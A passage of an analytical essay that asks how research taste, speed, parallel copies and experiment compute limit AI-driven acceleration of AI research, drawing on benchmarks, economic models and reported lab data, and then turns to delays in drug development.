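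Small differences in ability could therefore produce large differences in output, but so could luck. An early success brings money, students and good colleagues, which make the next success more likely. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate ability from luck by following citations over whole careers. They found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Their data fitted a model in which each paper's impact is a random draw multiplied by a factor that differs between scientists but stays constant over each career.

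That factor may measure ability, but it may also reflect a permanent position at a famous university. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the inequality is due to ability alone. This matters a good deal for AI because a company that copies its best researcher copies the ability but has to supply the chips, data and colleagues separately.

### Research taste as a multiplier

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quantifies this inequality in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model calculates research effort by multiplying research taste by the rate at which a company completes experiments, which depends on its coders and its experiment compute. Doubling taste therefore doubles research effort, while doubling the number of coders increases it by much less.

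The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1. In the 2025 version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, had a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplied taste by about 1.5, which happens to match the step in Davidson's example. A second parameter, the slope, sets how many standard deviations an AI's taste gains for a given rise in effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the forecasters' median values:

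| Forecaster | Taste of a top researcher (median = 1) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, before August 2026 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Eli Lifland, August 2026 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Brendan Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 4 | 3 |

The forecasters chose these values largely by judgement. A survey of twelve people gives some support to the assumption that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. Their answers implied that a standard deviation near the top of the profession is worth about as much as one nearer the middle. But the sample is very small, and the answers are only about humans.

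### Beyond the best human researcher

Davidson and the AI Futures Project both extend this pattern to AI systems better than any person. For a system nine standard deviations above the median, the 2025 values give a research taste of about 45. Nobody knows whether such a system would get 45 times as much out of each experiment.

There are good reasons to expect smaller gains. The search among 20 candidates had a limit of about 13, and the AI Futures Project's model also caps taste. Taste may also go out of date. If researchers acquire it by seeing how experiments turn out, an AI that moves quickly into an unfamiliar area will need new experiments there before it can trust its judgement.

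Davidson has considered the argument that gains could be larger because the first researcher to reach a new level of ability will find many ideas that are easy at that level and that nobody else could have had. An ordinary expert has thousands of equally able rivals who have already found the easy ideas. Davidson suggests testing this among people by checking whether the gap between the best researcher and the tenth best is worth more than similar gaps lower down, and he guesses that it is. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* covers what further scaling achieves once AI matches the top humans, and describes its answer as speculative.

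Both arguments may be right about different parts of research. Better judgement can prevent only so many wasted experiments in any one project, but the value of new ideas and better-chosen problems has no obvious limit. A forecast that uses a single multiplier for all three will be most reliable where better judgement mainly reduces the number of failed tests.

### How good is AI's experimental judgement?

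*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the most direct measurement of research taste in AI, separates taste from programming. It tested 20 models on eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second AI wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The tested model could use up to 40 hours on one H100. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and their best attempt was the standard for comparison.

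The score is a compute multiplier. A model that takes 20 hours of chip time to reach a result that took the expert 40 hours scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

A multiplier of this kind shortens the wait for training runs, which speed and numbers don't. In the fifty-week project, a researcher who thought infinitely fast would still have had to wait ten weeks for her training runs. If she also needed 2.3 times less training to learn the same things, she would wait a little over four weeks, and the maximum speedup would rise from 5 to 11.5. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure taste, argues that taste matters for the same reason, because a model that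 picks the right experiment learns more from less computing power.

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final results, regardless of how long they took. By this measure, progress was much slower, with scores doubling every 14.6 months, and it did not speed up. Newer models thus reach an expert's result much sooner, but their lead at the end of the 40 hours is growing more slowly. This suggests that better judgement has so far mostly cut out wasted experiments.

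The solutions fit this reading. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Some adjusted a known recipe, others combined or modified known components, and none contained a component new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs found no new components either. But the human experts didn't invent anything in these tasks either, and 72% of their submissions were combinations of known methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to make invention worthwhile.

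The human experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. On versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance. Researchers in AI companies often have to devise their own measure of success, so the headline figure of 2.3 probably overstates how well these models would do there.

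TasteVal also tests whether a fast thinker can make up for ordinary judgement by planning while experiments run. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to predict results and list reasons for stopping a run early, and it read much more widely. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, about as much as the leading models gain in six weeks, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect may be zero. The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53%.

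The AI Futures Project took these results as a reason to expect faster progress, and early results led Lifland to raise his two estimates. Kokotajlo's parameters imply that taste doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability that is rising by about 15 points a year. On TasteVal, taste has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. However, TasteVal gives every researcher a fixed problem, so it can't show whether AI is improving as quickly at choosing problems.

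### Optimising code and choosing the next step

Anthropic has given each new model the same optimisation test since at least May 2025. The model has to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

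Because the task stayed the same, the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview was 13 times as good a researcher as a person. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and we don't know how far the person would have got in a week. Speed and persistence also raise the score, since the model can time every change and try again.

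A second test comes closer to measuring judgement alone. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher took a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the person had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

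Anthropic chose these moments because the person had made a poor choice, which gave the models an advantage. In 127 other moments when the person's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% were the true rates, a model would match the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions were weak. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore more informative than either number alone, though it still depends on Claude being a fair judge.

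### Many proposals, weak choices

When models also choose the research question, they produce plenty of reasonable ideas but have trouble picking the best. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small experiments, predict the results and rank the proposals. A separate AI then tried to carry out all 415 experiments. AI judges rated 194 of them as sound, valuable and new, and considered that 73 of those were non-obvious and went beyond the original paper.

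The models' first choice was the most valuable of the five experiments more often than a random pick would have been. But Kanke found no evidence that this choice was better than the experiment the model had written down first. On one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of a mathematical argument. Teams of copies cost more than single agents and didn't clearly propose better experiments.

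*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to write. The proposals covered the tasks and methods that people worked on, but rarely included the same concrete approaches. They scored only 18% of the human level on a measure of how well ideas matched. Matching human papers is a debatable standard, because a good idea that nobody else has had would count as a miss. To check this, experts reviewed proposals without knowing where they came from. They gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that matched no human paper, so most of these ideas were probably weaker. At least with these models, generating tens of thousands of proposals didn't make up for the lack of judgement.

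### When an expert's idea makes no difference

Good ideas may matter less when trying one takes very little time and computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small language models. A team of five copies worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Training a model with each method took about 30 minutes on a single chip, and most teams tried between 150 and 220 methods.

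Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The AI team's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison is uneven because the people submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the AI could improve its methods after each test. Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also makes the AI's result look better than it is.

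Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the AI chose its own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five copies five different human ideas didn't help either. Varied starting points did help in Anthropic's earlier experiment, but those were vague suggestions meant only to send the nine agents in different directions.

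Expert judgement may still add something to what the AI already knows. The AI was free to abandon the human idea after a fair trial and could test well over a hundred alternatives, so a good starting point would save perhaps a few hours. If each test took three months, a team could try only a handful of methods, and the choice of the first one would matter far more. People had also chosen the faults to work on and the benchmarks that defined success, so the study didn't test the choice of problem.

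### Mathematics as a test without experiments

AI has progressed very fast in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for training runs and a computer can check a formal proof. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

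Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain this rise. Even if every problem had been equally hard for the 2025 model, it would have needed about 73 attempts at each to reach that score, and some problems were far beyond it. Most of the rise therefore probably came from better models. They are better partly because they can reason productively for longer, so the benchmark doesn't fully separate the quality of thinking from the time spent on it.

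AI has also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof, though Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that it gave too little credit to the human work it builds on. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture on 4 December.

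These successes may reflect an advantage in numbers as well as better thinking. Better thinking seems to have mattered, since many able people had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 without proving it. But if each of the roughly 10,000 agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did ten days of a researcher's work per day, together they did about 400 researcher-years every day. In a week, that would be 2,800 researcher-years, which may rival all the work people had done on the problem.

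Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one researcher working with Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in model use, or nearly $1,700 an hour. That would pay for about 75 agents at the $22 an hour that each of Anthropic's nine agents cost, though Mythos Preview may be more expensive. The result therefore seems to have depended on both a strong model and a good deal of parallel work.

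It is unclear how long the models ran to produce the Yang–Mills and Poincaré results, or how many attempts failed. OpenAI used an unreleased model for the Poincaré result, which suggests that the model's strength mattered but doesn't show how much. To separate the effect of better thinking from the effects of speed and numbers, a company would have to give an older model the same number of agents and the same time on the same problem. Even that experiment would not test how well a model chooses problems, because mathematicians had long agreed that these were worth solving.

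## How far do experiments and computing power limit AI research?

A mathematician can often test an idea by thinking about it for longer. AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and that takes chips and time however fast they think.

### What AI researchers wait for

Researchers most often wait for trial runs, in which they train one small model with a proposed change and another without it, then compare the two. The smallest trials finish in minutes, so writing the code takes longer than running it. Bigger ones take days or weeks and compete with other projects for chips.

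Full-sized training runs take much longer. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest take three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Adding chips to a run that already uses a great many does little to shorten it, because the chips can share the work of each small update to the model but have to exchange results before they start the next one.

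AI systems that do research also have to wait for their successors to be trained. Some improvements help them at once, such as better tools or software that runs the existing model more cheaply. A better method of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, helps only after the company has used it to train a new model. If each generation takes three months to train and helps to design the next, there can be at most four generations in a year, even if the design work takes no time. More efficient methods can raise this limit. A method that needs half the computing power lets a company train an equally capable model in about half the time, though companies have usually preferred to train a stronger model.

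Companies publish little about how they divide their chips among these uses. One of the few public figures is for OpenAI, which spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu (2025) take this figure from the news site The Information in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Experiments therefore received about a quarter of the two combined. The share depends on definitions, since a large trial of a model that is never released could count as either research or training. The figure also dates from before AI agents wrote much of the companies' code. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a future company with fully automated research would use a fifth of its chips to run the AI researchers, leaving at most four fifths for everything else.

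### One set of data, two answers

How much these limits matter depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking more carefully. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In their model, research effort is

[γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is research labour and γ sets the weight of compute. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when chips get cheaper relative to staff. With w for the wage and p for the price of compute, the relationship is

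ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 2 will use four times as much compute per employee. If σ is 0, it will use the same amount as before.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. They took wages from financial statements where they could and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used rental prices for the chips each company was probably using. Their estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour appear to replace each other easily.

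They then tried a second model, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They calculate this number by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a factor, x, that reflects how well small trials predict large ones. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. This model gives an estimate for σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

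The same spending has different implications in the two models. In the first, the input is computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade while companies devoted a growing share of their budgets to it. Buyers who spend a larger share of their money on something when its price falls are substituting it for other things, which implies a σ above 1. In the second, the input is experiments at a fixed fraction of full size, which became more expensive relative to wages because the largest AI models grew faster than chips became cheaper. Companies were therefore devoting a growing share of their budgets to something that was becoming more expensive, as we would expect if they couldn't do without it.

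The data can't show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, as OpenAI did in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments whatever they cost, which makes it hard to detect companies economising on them. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first model has a different problem, because if raw computing power were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, yet it fell from 2.58 to about 0. Training runs also grew rapidly throughout the period, so it is hard to separate the effect of their growth from the effect of prices with 27 observations.

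### How small can a useful experiment be?

The second model assumes that researchers need bigger experiments as the largest models grow, and there is some evidence for this. A researcher quoted in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) says that training a model on people's ratings of its answers worked on GPT-3 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2. If so, no number of experiments on GPT-2 would have shown that the method was useful. A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's article guesses that companies test new training methods at a scale of at least about a hundredth of the final size before adopting them.

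However, much of what researchers learned on small models still works on large ones. Today's largest models use the transformer, a 2017 design that researchers first tested on models tiny by current standards. If experiments were informative only about models of similar size, most past progress would be irrelevant to the much larger models of the future.

A company that can't run enough large experiments could also aim for a smaller final model. One suggestion in the discussion of Greenblatt and Lifland's article is that AutomatedCorp, their imaginary company with fully automated research, could settle for a training run about a thousand times smaller than the largest it could manage. It could then run many more experiments at close to the size of that final run, but it would give up perhaps four years' worth of algorithmic progress. That would be worthwhile if research went 20 times faster,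 but not if it went only twice as fast.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* is a recent example of research at small scale. Magic, which develops AI for programming, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the training compute, for roughly $0.5 million. With a run ten times larger, it then beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. The method therefore still worked after at least one tenfold increase in scale. But the larger run cost only about $4 million, so it doesn't show whether the method would work as well in the most expensive runs.

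### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

With the data inconclusive, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question through their three imaginary companies. All three have the same total computing power but very different amounts of labour:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed | World's best |
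| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chip-years per researcher | 12,500 | 2,500 | 50 |

AutomatedCorp's researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience one calendar year as 50 years. To them, ten million chips running for a year are equivalent to 200,000 chips running for 50 years.

Greenblatt and Lifland's intuition is that SlowCorp would be at least ten times less productive than NormalCorp, even though it can run just as many experiments. If experiments were nearly all that mattered, the two companies would do almost equally well, which Greenblatt and Lifland find implausible. Their guess of a twentyfold speedup for AutomatedCorp starts from their intuition about SlowCorp.

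The most serious objection is that AI companies have adapted to the amounts of labour and computing power they have now. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher and no practice in using them. It could not finish an ordinary pretraining run, which takes longer than a week. A commenter points out that if companies had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions, they would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated much of the testing that people now supervise. Such a company would still be slower than NormalCorp, though by an unknown amount. Part of the tenfold gap may therefore be due to the sudden change rather than the shortage of labour, and that part is not evidence of what extra labour would add.

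Greenblatt and Lifland reply that research stayed productive while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years, so today's mix of computing power and research labor is unlikely to be special. They also imagine aliens who have the same chips as we do but think 50 times more slowly. Our companies would look like AutomatedCorp to them, and an alien who expected little from faster thinking would be wrong about us. The same commenter answers that computing power grew gradually, which gave the field time to adjust. But he concedes that AutomatedCorp could probably adjust too, since its researchers would have 50 years of thinking time.

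The reply deals well with the claim that AutomatedCorp would be stuck with today's methods. It is less convincing about SlowCorp, and the estimate for AutomatedCorp is based on SlowCorp's supposed tenfold disadvantage. If the number of near-full-sized experiments is what matters, past growth in computing power is also less reassuring, because the largest models grew along with it.

The guess of 20 also depends heavily on σ. AutomatedCorp's extra speed multiplies its labour by 50. At the λ of 0.3 that Greenblatt and Lifland assume, its extra staff multiply it by only another 3.2, which makes about 160 in total before counting better judgement. If labour starts with a weight of 0.55 and compute with 0.45, as in Redwood Research's formula, Whitfill and Wu's equation gives:

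| σ between labour and experiment compute | Speedup from 160 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 2.58 | 64 |

Greenblatt and Lifland's figure of 20 is close to the result for a σ of 1, plus a little for the staff's ability. A σ of 0.8 would more than halve the gain, and Whitfill and Wu's data can't distinguish between a σ of 0 and a σ of 2.58.

### What five researchers expected in 2024

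People who ran such experiments for a living disagreed almost as widely. In March 2024, when AI agents could do little research, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 copies of each employee had replaced them, all thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra chips to run the copies. Forethought published the answers a year later. They are now a historical record of what specialists expected:

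| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Speedup | Effect of running experiments at smaller scale where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5–3 | 5% faster |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 | More than fixing every bug, which would make them 1.5–2 times as fast |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 | 10 times as fast |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 2.5–10 | "Massively" faster |
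| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3–10 | 15–20% faster |

The last column refers to the experimental part of a project. Most of the five thought the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that the company's experiments already had to wait for chips, so extra labour would not help enormously.

With λ at 0.5, 30 times the staff at 30 times the speed is again worth about 160 times the labour. The table of values for σ would then give about 2 for a σ of 0.5 and 16 for a σ of 1, which covers nearly the whole range of the researchers' answers. This overlap doesn't confirm either value, because the sample was very small and probably unrepresentative, with only five people found through the interviewers' own contacts. Forethought thinks they are best treated as representing researchers who expected fairly fast progress.

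The fourth researcher expected a tenfold speedup over the first three years' worth of progress, but only about a threefold speedup over ten years' worth. The speedup would fall like this if fast thinkers soon used up the ideas that need few experiments. The fifth researcher expected it to grow instead, from threefold to between fivefold and tenfold.

### What has AI labour done so far?

Some of this is already happening, as AI does much of the companies' work. The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge has risen eightfold, and most of that rise is recent. Kwa notes in his July 2026 analysis for METR that the amount was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026.

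The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer of 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. They compared what they produced using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. A METR trial in early 2025 gives good reason for caution, since developers in the trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

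Kwa, who puts the gain in each researcher's output at about 2.5, also shows that researchers must have been able to use the extra code. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, people who used to spend half their time coding could at most have doubled the code they produced, even with infinitely fast AI. If AI also makes the other half of their work 1.3 times as fast, his basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. These calculations concern the σ between coding and a researcher's other tasks, so they don't measure how easily labour can replace experiments.

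Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck because people review code more slowly than Claude writes it. Its staff also have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Anthropic expects that if AI took over the research completely, the pace would depend on the supply of computing power and how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR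 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and they saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check these judgements properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, where AI systems have improved fastest.

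If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa gets a similar figure, 1.77, from quite different data on the amount of code. But Kwa's figure depends on the exponent of 0.55, and METR's depends on a guess about how much of the increase AI caused, so the agreement may be partly luck.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% estimate of AI's share includes progress that these chips made possible. After allowing for them, he puts AI's share below half. For example, if labour and experiment compute grew by the same factor, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, labour would account for 55% of the combined gain. AI's share would then be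 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year, which alone makes research about 1.6 times as fast (3 to the power 0.45). To get the same gain from labour, a company would have to make its researchers about 2.5 times as productive, which is Kwa's estimate of the total productivity gain from AI coding agents so far. Whether AI deserves credit for chips that a company bought because AI had made chips more useful is partly a matter of definition. But the distinction between gains from AI and gains from extra chips is important for a forecast, because a company can't triple its chips every few weeks.

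A change in training methods is another possible cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale training of this kind later. If AI agents were the cause, we might expect the leading models to have accelerated twice, once from reasoning and again from the agents, but each company's models seem to have accelerated only once. METR accepts that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. METR's 80% figure refers to the current acceleration, which is harder to test in this way because there are only a few months of data.

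Most of the evidence suggests that Anthropic has sped up, and none of this has much bearing on that conclusion. The company told investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for a doubling of progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as evidence that it has already met it.

A controlled trial would be more informative than further analysis of the trends. METR has found it difficult to run one because many developers are no longer willing to work without AI. A company could instead give similar teams different numbers of chips for a few months. Comparing their results would show directly how much experiments limit research, and would avoid the problem Whitfill and Wu faced, which was that nearly everything grew at once.

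### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure of progress, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on code from the company's own collection. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

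METR considers this acceleration striking but says that establishing its causes will take more data. A sevenfold change in the slope doesn't mean that OpenAI's researchers are finding ideas seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training.

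gw thinks METR should have considered a simple explanation for the sudden improvement. OpenAI had trouble making its pretraining runs larger for two years, while its researchers went on finding better methods. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then quickly train larger models with chips that it had not been able to use well before. On this account, people did much of the work before AI agents were good enough to help.

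If the faster fall lasted eight months, it reduced the loss by roughly 0.10. Averaged over those eight months and the two years of slow improvement before them, the loss fell by about 0.055 a year, which is two and a half times the old rate instead of seven. Retraining can delay progress in this way because a better method has no effect on the loss until the company trains a large model with it.

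The measure has its own weaknesses. OpenAI's test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of the measurement. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems. Ivanov estimates the size of this omission in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*: among open models with the same pretraining loss, general ability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall.

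General measures of ability don't show the same sharp break as the loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, which might explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss figures are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about how much AI researchers contributed.

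### Which route eases the limit most?

Speed helps most with small experiments. When a trial runs in minutes but its code used to take days to write, a faster researcher can run many more trials in a week. The researchers interviewed in 2024 expected larger gains in small experiments than in big runs, where companies have usually fixed most of the bugs at smaller scale before they start.

Extra copies can also write code for more experiments, but they use chips that could have run those experiments. AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its chips to run its researchers. If it doubled their number, the share left for other work would fall from four fifths to three fifths. With a λ of 0.3 and a σ of 1, the extra researchers alone would make progress 1.12 times as fast, but the loss of experiments would leave it about 2% slower than before.

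Better choice of experiments works differently, because it gets more information from the same chips. A researcher might stop a hopeless run early, notice before a run starts that it won't answer the question, or find the smallest model on which an effect will show up. The last of these raises Whitfill and Wu's x. Doubling what each experiment teaches is equivalent to doubling experiment compute. For a company that already has 160 times NormalCorp's labour, the equation gives these gains from one more doubling of each kind, ignoring the cost in chips:

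| σ | Twice the speed | Twice the copies (λ = 0.3) | Twice as much learned per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| 2.58 | 1.96 | 1.22 | 1.03 |

Speed is worth most when σ is high, but then experiments hardly limit research. When σ is low, the company already has all the labour it can use, and only better experiments or more chips help. Choosing better experiments is therefore the route that most eases this limit.

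Researchers disagree about how much better experiment design would help. One of those interviewed in 2024 thought that even near-perfect choices of experiments would not be much better than those competent researchers already make, because noisy results limit how much anyone can learn. Two others expected better design alone to make the experimental part of a project two to five times as fast. In the later TasteVal tests, the best model matched human experts' results with less than half as much chip time, though only on fixed problems that fit on a single chip.

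## How far do physical experiments, trials and institutions limit other sciences?

AI researchers wait for computers, and a company can often shorten the wait with more chips or better software. Biologists and doctors also wait for cells to divide, animals to age and patients to recover or fall ill, and computing power doesn't speed up any of that. Drug development involves most of these delays, and the industry keeps records of how long they last.

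### One drug from idea to approval

Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published a widely used breakdown of drug research and development by stage in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), based on industry benchmarks and Lilly's own data. It starts after researchers have chosen a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. The last three columns below are rough judgements of how much each route would shorten a stage if the AI could think but not do laboratory work.

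| Stage | Years | Projects that pass | Faster thought | More copies | Better choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 1.0 | 80% | Some | Some | Much |
| Develop it into a promising group of molecules | 1.5 | 75% | Some | Some | Much |
| Improve the best of them | 2.0 | 85% | Some | Some | Much |
| Test it in animals | 1.0 | 69% | Little | Little | Some |
| Phase I: safety in a few dozen people | 1.5 | 54% | Little | Little | Little |
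| Phase II: first real test of whether it works | 2.5 | 34% | Little | Little | Some |
| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 | 70% | Little | Little | Some |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 91% | Some | Some | Little |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years in all, and about one project in 24 reaches the market. If AI reduced the time before the first human trial to zero, a drug would still take eight years, so development would be only 1.7 times as fast.

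Choosing better drugs to test would increase the number that succeed more than it would shorten the time each one takes. Two thirds of the drugs that enter phase II fail there, most often because they don't work well enough. If better predictions doubled the phase II success rate to 68%, the same trials would yield twice as many new drugs, each taking as long as before. Patients might still get a treatment much sooner, because companies often try a second approach only after the first has failed. A drug that fails at the end of phase II has spent four years in human trials, and a researcher who spotted the flaw beforehand would save that time.

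One of the covid vaccines took almost no time to design. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled its design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Years of earlier work on coronaviruses and on this type of vaccine had made the quick design possible, but the remaining steps still took eleven months, even though governments paid for nearly everything to happen at once.

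### Delays that more laboratories can and can't shorten

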